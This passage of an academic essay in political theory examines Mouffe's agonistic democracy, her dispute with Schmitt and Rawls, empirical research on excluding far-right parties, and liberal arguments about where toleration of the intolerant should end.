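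Power also shapes groups, which is part of what Mouffe and Laclau meant by hegemony, a term they took from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. Suppose the river towns once gave the vote only to landholders. A few generations later, tenants may think of themselves as people who do not vote, and hardly anyone remembers that the towns could have decided otherwise. Power settled a quarrel between tenants and landholders, and it also helped make them the groups they are. Mouffe thinks every consensus is the temporary result of a hegemony and excludes something. Since democrats cannot do without power, their task is to find forms of it that fit democratic values better.

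### What adversaries share

Adversaries share an allegiance to liberty and equality for all, which Mouffe calls the "ethico-political principles" of liberal democracy, but disagree about what these principles mean and how to put them into practice. A neoliberal may oppose an inheritance tax because people should be free to give away what they own, while a social democrat supports it because large fortunes give some citizens more influence than others. Each appeals to a principle the other accepts, and neither wants to take away the other's vote. Mouffe calls this a "conflictual consensus", in which citizens agree on the principles but know them only through rival interpretations, such as the liberal-conservative, the social-democratic and the radical-democratic.

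Mouffe distinguishes adversaries from competitors, whom she describes as rival elites who want to take one another's places without changing the relations of power. Adversaries want to change those relations, and their projects are incompatible, so one side has to lose. The antagonism between them remains, but democratic procedures give it a form that both sides can accept.

Mouffe thinks reason alone cannot settle these conflicts, so she likens accepting an adversary's view to a conversion, such as a scientist's adoption of a new paradigm as the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn described it. She sees compromises as only pauses in the struggle. Mouffe exaggerates how fixed political views are. A voter who turns against the death penalty after reading about innocent people on death row has changed her mind for a reason, and she may remain conservative on everything else.

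Mouffe's account of procedures is more persuasive. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, she argues that people can follow a common procedure only if they already agree in many of their judgements. A council that requires "a fair hearing" before each vote needs members who recognise roughly the same hearings as fair. Members who agree on a definition of fairness may still apply it differently. She infers that no procedure is purely neutral, and that people become democrats mainly by taking part in democratic practices, not by hearing arguments for them. She also wants parties to mobilise strong feelings for democratic ends.

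### A people without homogeneity

Schmitt saw little room for deep quarrels within a democratic people. In the 1926 preface to *The Crisis of Parliamentary Democracy*, he argued that democracy requires homogeneity and, if the need arises, the elimination of whatever is heterogeneous (page 9). His examples were Turkey, which had expelled its Greeks, and Australia, which kept out unwanted immigrants. He thought parliamentary democracy could not survive the contradiction between liberal equality, which extends to every human being, and democratic equality, which extends only to members of the people.

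Mouffe accepts that liberalism and democracy are in tension but thinks democracy benefits from it. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she describes liberal democracy as a union of two traditions, one concerned with individual liberty and the other with popular sovereignty. Individual rights limit what the people may decide, so no arrangement can fully satisfy both. No settlement is therefore final, and parties can always propose a different balance.

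Mouffe also argues that Schmitt offers a false choice between a people that is already united and no people at all. In her view, politics produces a people's unity and can later revise it. She replaces homogeneity with a "commonality" strong enough to create a people but compatible with religious, moral and political pluralism.

Mouffe stresses that Schmitt's homogeneity need not be racial, since he mentions civic virtue as another basis for it. Çelik (2019), in *Chantal Mouffe’un Agonistik Demokrasi Kuramına Eleştirel Bir Bakış*, replies that if homogeneity can take many forms, race can be one of them. Çelik is right, and Schmitt's example of Turkey gives little reason to think Schmitt would have objected. A democrat who wants to rule out race must say what the members of a people should have in common. Mouffe's answer is an allegiance to liberty and equality for all.

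### Where pluralism ends

This allegiance also marks the limit of what Mouffe would tolerate. In *On the Political* (2005), she argues that a democratic society cannot treat those who reject its basic institutions as legitimate adversaries. In her view, it should exclude some demands because they threaten those institutions, not because they are evil. In her 2000 paper, she adds that people who make such decisions should take responsibility for them instead of claiming that general principles left them no choice. *Agonistic Critiques of Liberalism* (Fossen 2008) quotes a passage in which she holds that the frontier between legitimate and illegitimate positions is political and "should remain contestable".

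Suppose a religious party wins a tenth of the seats in a parliament and proposes that judges of its faith decide marriage, divorce and inheritance cases among believers. In the mildest version, both spouses must consent, and either can appeal to an ordinary court. The party is then an adversary in Mouffe's sense, because it defends the proposal on grounds of religious liberty, and its opponents object on grounds of equality for women whose families might pressure them to consent.

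The Canadian province of Ontario had a debate of this kind after 2003, when a Muslim group announced plans to arbitrate family disputes under Islamic law. Marion Boyd, a former attorney general, recommended allowing religious arbitration with stronger safeguards. The province instead ended binding religious arbitration of family disputes. Its supporters lost the debate, but nobody had reason to treat them as enemies of democracy.

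In a harsher version, the religious courts have authority over everyone born into the faith, daughters inherit half as much as sons, and nobody can opt out. Mouffe would exclude this demand. She argues in *On the Political* that a democracy cannot allow conflicting principles of legitimacy to coexist, and she rejects separate legal systems for some groups of immigrants. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in 2003, when it upheld Turkey's ban on the Welfare Party partly because the party's leaders supported separate legal systems. But a uniform family law is a basic institution in only some democracies. India applies different family laws to different religious communities, and Israel leaves marriage to religious authorities, yet both hold competitive elections.

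The party could still be an adversary in other respects. Mouffe writes of excluding demands. A parliament can reject the compulsory courts, or a constitution can forbid them, while the party's deputies keep their seats and still vote on taxes and schools. The party becomes an enemy if it plans to reserve public office for believers or to use a majority to make its changes irreversible. It would then deny its opponents the right to continue defending their ideas, the right that distinguishes an adversary from an enemy.

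Religion alone does not determine whether Mouffe counts someone as an adversary or an enemy. Gillin's *A postsecular agonism?* traces a shift in her work from a fairly restrictive secularism towards a more open approach to religion in public life.

The line between adversaries and enemies is hardest to draw in cases between the mild and the extreme. A party may argue that equality means equal respect for communities, including their right to govern their own families, while its opponents answer that equality belongs to individuals. The two sides are adversaries if both views count as interpretations of equality, but if only the second does, the party has rejected the principle and is an enemy. Those who decide must therefore already have an interpretation of equality, which is what adversaries are supposed to dispute. Mouffe can accept this, because she says the line is political and contestable.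 But then her distinction is not enough to settle the hard cases, and the majority will usually decide them by its own interpretation.

A government that followed Mouffe's advice would tell the party that the country's institutions are based on equal citizenship, that compulsory religious courts would end it, and that the majority will therefore vote the proposal down. It would not call the believers wicked or irrational. A practical advantage is that the party can later drop its demand without admitting fault.

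If a government defends equal citizenship only because its institutions rest on it, a theocracy could defend its own institutions in the same way. Çelik argues that calling an anti-liberal settlement illegitimate requires moral principles, and that this brings Mouffe closer to the deliberative democrats she criticises. The objection is correct. Mouffe can reasonably ask a government not to judge morally the people whose demands it excludes, but the government still needs a moral reason for excluding those demands.

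### Does moral condemnation create enemies?

Mouffe blames the rise of the extreme right on established parties that had grown too alike, and she predicts that excluding it on moral grounds will make hostility worse. If the main parties condemn the extreme right as evil, people start to see politics as a conflict between good and evil instead of left and right, and they refuse to bargain with opponents they consider evil.

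Mouffe has often used Austria as an example. The two largest parties governed together for much of the postwar period, which let the far-right Freedom Party present itself as the only real opposition. It won 27 per cent of the vote in 1999 and entered the government the next year, and the other EU member states responded with diplomatic sanctions. She saw the sanctions as a moral reaction that let governments avoid asking why so many people had voted for the party. Once in office, the party's members quarrelled and its vote fell to 10 per cent in 2002, which suggests that taking part in government can damage a populist party more than outrage does. But the party recovered and came first in the 2024 election.

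Belgium is a harder case for her. From around 1990 the other parties refused all cooperation with the far-right Vlaams Blok. The party still grew, reaching 24 per cent of the vote in the 2004 Flemish election. Its successor, Vlaams Belang, fell to about 6 per cent in 2014 before recovering strongly in 2019. The refusal to cooperate lasted throughout, so it cannot explain both the rise and the fall.

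Comparative studies support the first half of her prediction better than the second. Kai Arzheimer and Elisabeth Carter (2006) studied elections in seven West European countries and found that people were more likely to vote for the extreme right where a grand coalition of the main parties had been governing. Mouffe would expect this, although a crisis may also lead the main parties to form a grand coalition and separately drive voters to the extremes.

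In *The Party as Pariah*, Joost van Spanje and Wouter van der Brug (2007) found that anti-immigration parties tended to stay extreme where other parties shunned them, and to become more moderate where other parties did not. But *Radical Right-Wing Populist Parties in Western Europe* (2016), edited by Tjitske Akkerman, Sarah de Lange and Matthijs Rooduijn, found that most such parties remained radical even after gaining influence or entering government. Parties that seem willing to moderate are also easier to cooperate with, so some of the apparent effect of exclusion may arise because other parties shun those that seem unlikely to moderate.

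The results on voters are also mixed, and the effect of condemnation apparently depends on the circumstances. Van Spanje and Claes de Vreese (2015) found that the decision to prosecute the Dutch politician Geert Wilders for hate speech increased support for his party, perhaps because it won the party sympathy. But in a later study, van Spanje and Rachid Azrout found that stigmatising news coverage of a party reduces its support.

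None of these studies measures exactly Mouffe's prediction that people come to see their opponents as enemies. Psychologists have come closer. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2005) found that people wanted more distance from those who disagreed with them on an issue they regarded as moral. Timothy Ryan, in *No Compromise* (2017), found that people who see an issue in moral terms are less willing to accept compromises on it. These findings support Mouffe's view of how moral language affects the people who use it, but not her view of how it affects the people they condemn. A direct test would compare parties excluded on moral grounds with parties excluded on openly political ones. That would be hard because politicians usually give both kinds of reason in the same speech.

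### Whether a group needs an outsider

If a "we" can exist only by excluding a "they", no political community could include everyone. Abizadeh (2005), in *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?*, rejects this conclusion. Two common arguments for it are that a person becomes a self only through recognition by other people and that people develop a sense of self only in conversation. Abizadeh replies that what holds for each person need not hold for the group they form. The members of a village can recognise and talk to one another even if their village has never had contact with another.

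He also argues that Mouffe confuses difference with otherness. Derrida's point about meaning requires a contrast, but not necessarily with an actual group of outsiders. The river towns could define themselves against the wars they once fought against each other. Many Germans similarly define their democracy against the Nazi state, though the people who ran it are dead.

Abizadeh argues that Schmitt makes a related mistake by conflating internal sovereignty, a state's authority over its own people, with external sovereignty, its independence from other states. A world state would have the first without needing the second. It might be undesirable or impossible to achieve, but the idea is not self-contradictory.

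Mouffe could defend more easily her more careful claim that the contrast between "we" and "they" can always become hostile, not that it always is. Even an all-inclusive community may divide into hostile groups, as civil wars show. But we can know this from history, without any theory of how identities form. The constitutive outside then adds little to Mouffe's warning, and it no longer proves that every "we" must exclude somebody.

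### Why contest is worth having

Mouffe writes that liberals such as Rawls treat pluralism as a fact to be managed, whereas she treats it as a value. Fossen argues that this does not justify agonism. Depending on which kind of pluralism she values, she has to explain why disagreement is better than agreement, or why a society should want a greater variety of identities when she herself says that not all differences deserve support. If she answers that pluralism is valuable because it makes democratic contest possible, she still has to explain why contest is valuable.

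Fossen similarly argues that even if every consensus contains traces of power, it does not follow that every consensus is bad, because some uses of power are legitimate. Abolishing slavery took a great deal of force, and the present consensus against slavery excludes would-be slaveholders, but nobody need regret that. Mouffe therefore needs a standard for telling good exclusions from bad ones. Fossen notes that she sometimes seems to think appeals to reason are nothing but power. He suggests that she could make do with the weaker claim that power always has some influence on reasoning, so people should be able to challenge the results of that reasoning.

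He thinks the missing value is emancipation, a continuing effort to expose and repair the harm that exclusion does. Calling an agreement rational can hide the people it leaves out, and calling them unreasonable can make others less willing to listen. Contest gives those people a chance to object. On this reading, agonists criticise liberals for failing to live up to their own ideals. This fits Mouffe's work reasonably well, since she connects democracy with challenging subordination. It also lets her judge exclusions by asking whom they harm and whether those people can still fight back.

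### The agreement beneath the conflict

The Swedish political theorist Eva Erman and the British theorist Andrew Knops both argue that Mouffe relies on the kind of agreement she rejects. In *What Is Wrong with Agonistic Pluralism?* (2009), Erman contends that opponents need some shared understanding even to recognise that they are in conflict. Two people who mean entirely different things by "equality", for example, are talking past each other. If so, communication aimed at understanding is part of the conflict from the start, not only after someone has tamed it.

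Knops (2012), in *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation*, accuses Mouffe of a performative contradiction, meaning that the act of stating her thesis conflicts with it. The objection is that she offers everyone reasons to accept that no universal rational consensus is possible. This is less damaging than it sounds, because Mouffe can argue for a claim without supposing that everybody could be brought to accept it. A philosopher may give excellent reasons for thinking that philosophers will never all agree about free will, and her reasons are no worse if some philosophers reject them.

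Knops also objects that Mouffe takes agreement on liberty and equality for granted. The political theorist Fuat Gürsözlü replies on her behalf that this agreement is itself a hegemony, and that she never claimed otherwise. Knops answers that if some agreements are less partial than others, there must at least conceivably be a least partial one, which would include everyone's interests. This doesn't follow, because people may be able to make an agreement more inclusive without ever being able to make it fully inclusive, just as some flat maps distort the globe less than others but none can show all of it without distortion.

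Knops's argument about comparison is better. To call a consensus hegemonic is to say that it presents a partial view as universal, which one can show only by comparing that view with what it leaves out. If the landholders claim to speak for the whole valley, the tenants have to explain which interests the landholders have ignored. Both sides then understand the situation better. Knops therefore treats agonism as the stage of a discussion in which people bring out their differences, before they look for an agreement that takes account of more of them.

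Mouffe would not accept that role for agonism. For her, allegiance to democratic principles comes more from shared practices and passions than from arguments, and discussion always ends with a decision that excludes something. In *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, Mouffe attributes to liberal theorists the belief that different values would form a harmonious whole if people could bring them together. Her criticism is a fair warning against expecting too much from discussion. But she does need agreement on basic principles that is firm enough to settle who counts as an adversary. She therefore disagrees with the deliberative democrats less about whether a democracy needs a consensus than about how people reach it and whether to call it rational.

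### What keeps adversaries from becoming enemies

The American political theorist Stephen White asks why anyone who sees politics as Schmitt does would stop at agonism. If the struggle between friends and enemies comes first, people will follow democratic rules only as long as they help their own side. White takes up Schmitt's comparison of limited war to a duel, arguing that a duellist who wants above all to defeat his enemy should shoot a moment before the signal. His main example of what happens when a leader divides the country into friends and enemies, and treats its institutions accordingly, is Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 American election.

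Mouffe answers that liberal democratic institutions, if citizens understand them properly, can shape hostility so that it does less harm. White finds this naive because the people who run elections and courts may also think in terms of friends and enemies. Enough officials refused to help overturn the 2020 US election result, but he thinks it was uncomfortably close.

White is somewhat unfair to Mouffe's starting point. Mouffe says that enmity is always possible, not that people should act on it, and the possibility of civil war gives everyone a good reason to want rules that prevent it. But this reason is weakest for a party that expects to win easily. Such a party needs another motive for sparing its opponents, and the only one Mouffe provides is allegiance to liberty and equality for all. She can answer White by admitting that this allegiance has moral force, but that makes it harder to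 maintain her claim that the limits of democracy are political and not moral.

Mouffe's account of how enemies become adversaries also leaves out much of what sociologists know about conflict. Lewis Coser argued in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956) that a society is less likely to split when its conflicts cut across one another, so that opponents on one issue are allies on another. If the upstream towns contain both landholders and tenants, a dispute over the river will divide people differently from a dispute over the vote. Mouffe instead asks for a clear opposition between left and right, which gives voters a real choice but may also lead them to split into the same two camps on every issue.

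William Connolly and Bonnie Honig, two other leading theorists of agonism, give enemies a smaller role in their theories. Connolly, in *Identity\Difference* (1991), accepts that people define themselves by contrast with others and easily come to resent them for it. He thinks people are tempted to turn those others into enemies but can learn to resist by cultivating what he calls agonistic respect. Honig, in *Political Theory and the Displacement of Politics* (1993), is more concerned with what she calls remainders, the people and claims that do not fit even a well-designed political order. For example, a citizen who believes a prison sentence is fully justified may stop noticing its violence, and she thinks even a necessary punishment should leave some doubt. A ban on a violent movement would presumably leave a remainder too, so those who imposed it would have to keep asking whether they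 still needed it.

Mouffe thinks both are too optimistic, because their theories allow that politics might one day fully coincide with ethics. White has the opposite worry, that they give too little guidance about limits. A warrior could respect his opponents and still live by killing them, and armed vigilantes could imitate the law-breaking that Honig admires in oppressed groups. White suspects that both theorists rely on an idea of equality they never quite spell out. In his own version, everyone has an equal standing to challenge the rules they live under and to demand reasons for them. By this test, compulsory religious courts are objectionable because the daughters who inherit half as much cannot effectively contest the rule. The party that proposes such courts still keeps its right to argue for them. This test is openly moral, and it sets a more usable limit than Mouffe's.

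## Whether liberals can justify excluding the unreasonable

A liberal who sets an openly moral limit to toleration still has to defend it against people who reject the morality. John Rawls (1921–2002), the American philosopher whom Mouffe criticises most, tried to defend such a limit without needing their consent. In his view, a constitution is legitimate if all reasonable citizens could accept it, and someone who opposes it because he wants to impose his faith on others is not reasonable. His critics think he defined "reasonable" in a way that guarantees this result. Their criticism bears on two steps of the argument against liberal neutrality: that the criterion of exclusion rests on values the excluded reject, and that exclusion is therefore a political decision by those with power.

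### Agreement among reasonable citizens

Rawls regarded disagreement about religion and morality as the normal result of freedom. Even careful and honest people weigh complicated evidence differently, use vague concepts and draw on different experiences. He called these sources of disagreement the burdens of judgment. Gerald Gaus explains in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* that Rawls inferred a government would have to oppress people whose doctrines were also reasonable in order to unite a free society around one doctrine.

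In *Political Liberalism* (2005, first published in 1993), Rawls therefore looks for principles of justice that people can support from within many different doctrines. A Catholic may defend religious liberty because she believes God wants people to believe freely, and a sceptic may defend it because he thinks nobody knows which faith is true. Rawls calls such agreement an overlapping consensus and contrasts it with a truce, which each side would break if it became strong enough to win. He calls his principles "political" because they apply only to the basic institutions of society and do not depend on any one view of what makes a life good.

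Rawls treats reasonableness as a moral quality. Reasonable people are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep them if others do, and they accept that, given the burdens of judgment, they have no right to impose their own doctrine. Someone who believes that the earth is six thousand years old may be reasonable in this sense, while a brilliant general who plans to seize power is rational but unreasonable. Rawls's criterion of reciprocity requires anyone who proposes a basic rule to think that others could accept it as free and equal citizens, and not merely because they are weaker. In a 1997 essay, *Public Reason Revisited*, he rejects as unreasonable all doctrines, religious or secular, whose adherents want to settle basic political questions by the whole truth as they see it.

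Rawls did not expect many established religions to fail this test. He writes that the major faiths, "except for fundamentalism", can support a constitutional democracy, and he names Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council and much of Protestantism, Judaism and Islam. By his standard, Catholicism became reasonable only when the Council endorsed religious freedom in 1965. Until then, official teaching held that a Catholic state should restrict the public practice of other faiths where it could.

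Rawls adds in a footnote that doctrines rejecting democratic freedoms will probably always exist, and that this leaves citizens with the practical task of "containing them – like war and disease" (page 64). He says little about what containment involves. Badano and Nuti's *Politicizing Political Liberalism* (2024) has since examined the question at book length, and political theorists discuss measures ranging from answering hateful speech to banning it.

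Rawls had been more specific in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he discussed an intolerant sect. The sect has no right to complain if others deny it equal liberty, because people may complain only about violations of principles they themselves acknowledge. Even so, others may restrict its freedom only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. Rawls thus separates the question of whether a doctrine is unreasonable from the question of whether the state may act against its followers.

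Even so, the position of unreasonable citizens is uncomfortable. The philosopher Alessandro Ferrara, who defends Rawls but states the objection fully, describes them as living on an "inner periphery" of society (quoted in Croce 2024, *Democracy and Its Matter*). On his account, they have rights they did not help to shape and live under policies whose principles they do not endorse, and nobody even owes them a justification.

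### Mouffe's charge

Mouffe, in *Justice et rationalité* (1995), begins with Rawls's description of reasonable persons as people who can act as free and equal citizens of a constitutional regime and who have a lasting will to cooperate on fair terms. She argues that anyone who fits this description has practically accepted the basic principles of liberalism. Rawls then separates the pluralism of all existing doctrines from the pluralism of reasonable ones, and seeks agreement on justice only among people with reasonable doctrines. By then he has already set aside everyone who would have dissented from liberal principles. Similarly, the council of the river federation might define a fair-minded town as one willing to live under a charter like the federation's, and then announce that every fair-minded town supports its charter.

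As elsewhere, Mouffe accepts that pluralism must have limits, and she does not want to include the dissenters. She thinks Rawls is mistaken to present these limits as requirements of morality and reason, a criticism she repeated ten years later in *The limits of John Rawls's pluralism* (Mouffe, 2005). The mistake matters because it lets him say that a well-ordered society is free of oppression, since only the exercise of reason determines whom it excludes. She answers that the oppression is still there, and that Rawls has made it invisible by equating the reasonable with the liberal.

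Mouffe is right that the definition of "reasonable" contains a good deal of liberalism. The phrase "free and equal citizens" alone rules out anyone who thinks that God gave believers authority over unbelievers. But agreement among the remaining citizens is still significant, because they disagree about God, sex, property and death, and it was not obvious that one constitution could be acceptable to all of them. If Catholics and atheists both support a constitution for their own reasons, that is evidence that it treats them fairly, but not that it treats theocrats fairly, since their agreement was never sought.

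This objection does not depend on Mouffe's politics. In *On Practical Constructivism and Reasonableness*, Besch (2004) argues that Rawls and other leading political liberals offer a justification only to people who are reasonable in a "substantive but unvindicated sense", which means that they assume a standard of reasonableness without defending it to those who fall short of it.

Mouffe's broader accusation is weaker. Rawls hoped that citizens would agree on principles of economic justice as well as on the constitution. She infers that in his ideal society only unreasonable people could question those principles, and she calls this vision rather frightening. But she admits that he expected rival conceptions of justice to compete for a long time, and in his later work he described his own conception as one of a family of reasonable ones. A citizen who would allow larger inequalities than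 Rawls, but would guarantee everyone enough to make real use of their freedoms, can therefore still be reasonable by his definition. Mario Cunningham, drawing on Ferrara and Alexander Kaufman, also replies that Mouffe overlooks the role of dissent in Rawls's account of public debate.

Mouffe also faces the problem of containment. Jones (2014), in *Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic Project*, argues that she never adequately explains what should happen to people who reject liberty and equality, the principles she requires adversaries to share. Rawls at least says when the state may not act against such people.

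### Liberalism without a claim to truth

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher and severe critic of Schmitt, thinks that Rawls left himself exposed to Schmitt by trying to avoid controversy. Rawls claims only that his principles are reasonable, not that they are true or that a liberal way of life is better than others. He limits his claim so that people who disagree about everything else need not fight about these principles. Dyzenhaus replies, in a 1996 article that Croce quotes, that a state built on them is not neutral in its consequences, because its public culture will undermine unreasonable doctrines and even merely illiberal ones.

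Suppose a strict religious community keeps the peace and asks only to be left alone. Its children learn at the public school that they are free to leave, and every year some of them do. The elders ask what right the state has to dissolve their way of life. Some liberals can answer that people live better when they choose for themselves. Rawls cannot, because that answer takes a side on what makes a life good. If he says only that the state's principles are the reasonable ones, the elders will ask who decided what counts as reasonable.

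Almost every law helps some ways of life more than others, but this alone does not refute liberal neutrality, because most liberals claim only that the state's reasons or intentions are neutral. Dyzenhaus's stronger point is that Rawls has ruled out some of the best reasons for accepting these uneven effects.

Rawls came close to conceding this for the most serious cases. He writes that if someone insists a question such as salvation is important enough to justify civil strife, liberals may have no choice but to deny it, and so assert part of their own wider doctrine (*Political Liberalism*, page 152). He would therefore drop his restraint in just the kind of crisis that interested Schmitt. In the 1997 essay he also says that people who reject constitutional democracy may see politics as a relation of friend or foe, and that political liberals do not engage with those who think this way.

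Liberals could rely on a single moral principle, such as respect for persons, instead of a complete theory of the good life. Dyzenhaus (1998), in *Charles Larmore, The Morals of Modernity*, argues that this approach presents the American philosopher Charles Larmore with a dilemma. If liberals take respect for persons seriously as a moral principle, they have adopted the kind of comprehensive doctrine they meant to avoid. If they interpret it so loosely that nobody could object, it no longer restrains anyone. Larmore replied in a letter that there is nothing defensive about starting politics from a moral principle.

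The dilemma leaves out principles that are strict about one matter and imply nothing about the rest. A hospital may forbid its surgeons to operate without the patient's consent. This rule restrains surgeons a great deal, but they can obey it without any opinion on whether a long life is better than a short and adventurous one. The hospital will still come into conflict with a surgeon who believes he must save patients against their will. Similarly, a liberal state that rests on respect for persons can avoid taking sides on most of what divides its citizens, but it has to contradict those who think some people may rule others for the good of their souls.

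### Admitting the moral premise

Van de Wall (2023), in *The Dilemma Between Neutralization and Politicization*, describes how liberals looked for ever less controversial grounds for a neutral state. Earlier liberals had appealed to scepticism about the good life, the value of experimenting with different ways of living, or individual autonomy, but many believers reject all of these. In *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), Larmore proposed instead that people who disagree should retreat to ground they share, because they owe one another equal respect. They owe it to anyone who can work out a coherent view of the world, including someone who simply follows the traditions of his ancestors. Larmore admitted that this argument is not morally neutral.

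He later made the admission central to his argument. In *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism* (1999), he argued that respect for persons must bind citizens whether or not they agree to it, since it is the reason for seeking their agreement. Similarly, two towns can choose the terms of a treaty, but they cannot create the duty to keep treaties by writing it into one, because that clause would bind them only if the duty already existed.

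This reply means that Larmore can no longer present liberalism as common ground for everyone. He has to tell the town that must convert its neighbours by force that it is wrong about what people owe one another. Mouffe points out that in the 1987 book he set aside the objections of people who reject equal respect or have no interest in rational debate. As she paraphrases him, such people need only be prevented from doing harm. She comments that liberalism is easy to justify if it only has to be justified to people who already hold liberal values. Her objection was fair against someone who claimed that his values were uncontroversial, but it has less force against someone who openly says he thinks the other side is mistaken.

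Jonathan Quong defends the circularity that Mouffe identified. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) he argues that political liberals should ask whether people who already see society as fair cooperation between free and equal citizens could justify laws to one another, given all the disagreement that freedom produces. The theory's reasonable citizens are an idealised group defined by their acceptance of these premises, and whether the actual population accepts them is a separate question. Quong does not think political liberals should be trying to persuade people who reject liberal values.

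This makes the theory consistent, but Quong's argument gives people who reject its premises no reason to accept them. If most people in a country came to reject those premises, the theory would be no less sound, but hardly anyone there would share the agreement it describes. In *The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens* (2004), Quong holds that unreasonable people have the same rights as everyone else, but that no right protects them in pursuing unreasonable aims. An official who applies this has to work out which aim an activity serves, which is much harder than finding out whether someone damaged property.

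The German philosopher Rainer Forst, whose account of toleration the argument has relied on from the start, thinks liberals can offer more than a premise. He reads Rawls's *Political Liberalism* as proposing a moral doctrine in the spirit of Kant that is still compatible with many views of life. Forst himself holds that a limit to toleration is justified if nobody could reject it with reciprocal and general reasons. Reasons are reciprocal if people claim nothing for themselves that they deny to others, and do not simply assume that others share their values. They are general if they take into account the objections of everyone affected. The crusading town fails on reciprocity, since it demands freedom of worship for itself and would take it from its neighbours. But the federation must listen to the town's objections before it can say so, which is better than dismissing the town as unreasonable.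 Forst's standard depends on a strong moral claim, that everyone owes everyone else such reasons, including people who believe that God's command is reason enough. The town's priests will say that this is the point in dispute.

### Levels of toleration

Some of the suspicion about excluding the intolerant comes from the word "intolerance", which covers both persecuting a sect and stopping the persecutors. In *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy* (2026), Godfrey-Smith separates the two using a model he developed with the biologist Ben Kerr. He defines tolerance as not interfering, and interference as an attempt to coerce or constrain someone, which includes threats and legal penalties but not polite argument.

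In one town, some people rest on Saturday and others on Sunday. Choosing a day is what Godfrey-Smith calls a base-level behaviour, since no option interferes with anyone else's choice. One Saturday the miller's men block the road to the chapel, which is first-order intolerance. A constable who clears the road shows second-order intolerance, because he is intolerant of the blockade rather than of anyone's day of rest. If he had watched and done nothing, he would have shown second-order tolerance. The constable has not interfered with anyone's worship, including the miller's, though the miller might complain that the constable is just as intolerant as he is.

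Many liberal states tolerate base-level choices but not interference with them. Popper and Rawls saw this intolerance as a compromise of tolerance. Godfrey-Smith thinks it need not be one, because one policy concerns the choices and the other concerns interference with them. The model also exposes some inconsistencies. A homophobe who persecutes other homophobes punishes people for doing what he does himself. A government would be open to the same criticism if it fined men for tearing off women's headscarves in the street and also forbade women to wear them there.

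But the model does not show which combination is right, and Godfrey-Smith says that he and Kerr intended it to be neutral about this. A persecuting state can have equally orderly policies, forbidding heretical worship and punishing officials who fail to stop it. One has to value people's freedom to choose their own worship to prefer the constable, and the miller does not value it. People can also disagree about what counts as choosing and what counts as interfering. A father who arranges his daughter's marriage may think he is practising his religion, while she thinks he is interfering with her life.

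Godfrey-Smith and Kerr point out a further difficulty. If higher-order policies exist only to protect choices at the base level, the state soon has a reason to interfere with almost everyone above that level, such as the neighbour who saw the blockade and said nothing. If the state instead respects free choices of every kind, the miller's decision to block the road also deserves some respect, and stopping him is a compromise after all. A liberal can answer that people are free to choose for themselves and not for others, but this is again a moral claim.

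### Three meanings of "decision"

Critics who call the limit of toleration a decision may mean that it depends on a moral premise some people reject, that somebody has to apply it to particular cases, or that no reason could count for or against it. The third claim would be by far the most damaging to liberals, and critics often speak as if it followed from the other two.

Mouffe and Dyzenhaus show that the liberal criterion for exclusion rests on a contested moral premise. Rawls's definition of the reasonable contains such a premise, as do the replies of Larmore, Quong and Forst, and Godfrey-Smith's model yields no recommendations without one. The strongest liberal theories therefore do not refute the claim that the criterion rests on values the excluded reject, and most of these theorists acknowledge this.

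Van de Wall's work bears on the need for someone to apply the limit. He builds on the political theorist Peter Balint, who describes neutrality as a "range concept", meaning that a state can be neutral only among some set of people and ways of life. The idea of neutrality cannot settle how wide that range should be. He adds the political theorist Cécile Laborde's argument that someone with authority must also decide where private life ends and public concern begins. For example, a state must decide whether a father's control over his daughter's marriage is a private matter before it can be neutral about private matters.

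Van de Wall goes too far in concluding that a neutral state must first decide who its enemy is. In Balint's account, the state forbids some ways of life outside the range and merely tolerates others that it disapproves of. Few people in either group are enemies in Schmitt's sense, whom the state might have to fight and kill. For example, a parliament that refuses to fund a church with illiberal views draws a boundary without treating the church as an enemy.

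None of these arguments shows that reasons are irrelevant to where the limit is drawn. Schmitt's theory does imply something like this. Ferrara observes that, for Schmitt, the only test of a line between friend and enemy is whether it succeeds in rallying people to defend it. Croce agrees with him on this point, though he otherwise thinks Schmitt and Rawls are closer than Ferrara does. But the irrelevance of reasons follows from Schmitt's theory, and he gives no separate proof of it. Schmitt's test also sets him far apart from Rawls, who has to answer anyone who can show that an excluded group was willing to cooperate on fair terms.

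Mouffe offers some support by citing a passage from Wittgenstein about two people whose principles cannot be reconciled. Each calls the other a fool and a heretic, and "at the end of reasons comes persuasion". But Wittgenstein also asks whether he would give the other man reasons, and answers "Certainly". He doubts only how far they would go, and a reason can be good even if it fails to persuade an opponent.

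One could defend the claim that no reason counts by denying that there are any moral reasons, as some philosophers do. But Mouffe cannot use their argument against liberals alone, because it would apply equally to her preference for liberty and equality over theocracy and to her complaint that claims of neutrality hide oppression. If exclusion is a "political decision" only in the sense that its moral basis is contested and officials must apply it, then so is a law against child labour. Those with power enforce such a law, but their power does not make it right or wrong.

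### A sect that keeps the law

Imagine a sect whose members pay their taxes, obey the courts and have never hurt anyone. They teach openly that when they win a majority they will close every temple but their own. Until then they intend to use every freedom the law gives them.

The sect is unreasonable by Rawls's standard, since its respect for others is only a truce. Yet by his rule in *A Theory of Justice* it keeps its liberty as long as nobody has good reason to think free institutions are in danger. He also hoped that members of such a sect would gradually come to value a freedom they had long enjoyed. The change in Catholic teaching in 1965 gives this hope some support. A state that had outlawed political Catholicism in 1950 because of its doctrine would have been fighting people who changed their minds within fifteen years.

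Quong's principle may be stricter. It gives the sect a right to assemble and publish, but not for the purpose of taking away other people's freedom of worship, which is the sect's declared aim. Read literally, the principle would let the state stop the campaign at once, however small the sect. Liberals who share a moral premise can therefore disagree about when to act on it.

Godfrey-Smith's arguments may protect the sect for longer, at least while it is weak. He counts a call to have someone fired as an attempt to interfere if the caller is likely to have any influence, but perhaps not if everyone knows the caller is powerless. By analogy, a tiny sect's demand to close the temples may be mere speech, while the same demand from a large sect would be first-order intolerance. He also draws on a principle that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed in 1972 and later largely abandoned, that the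 state may not restrict speech on the ground that it might persuade listeners that a harmful act is worth doing. The state may punish the act, but it should let people make up their own minds. If it waits for the sect to act, though, the sect may by then control the police. Godfrey-Smith allows for restrictions in special settings such as elections, but he does not offer his argument as a complete guide to emergencies.

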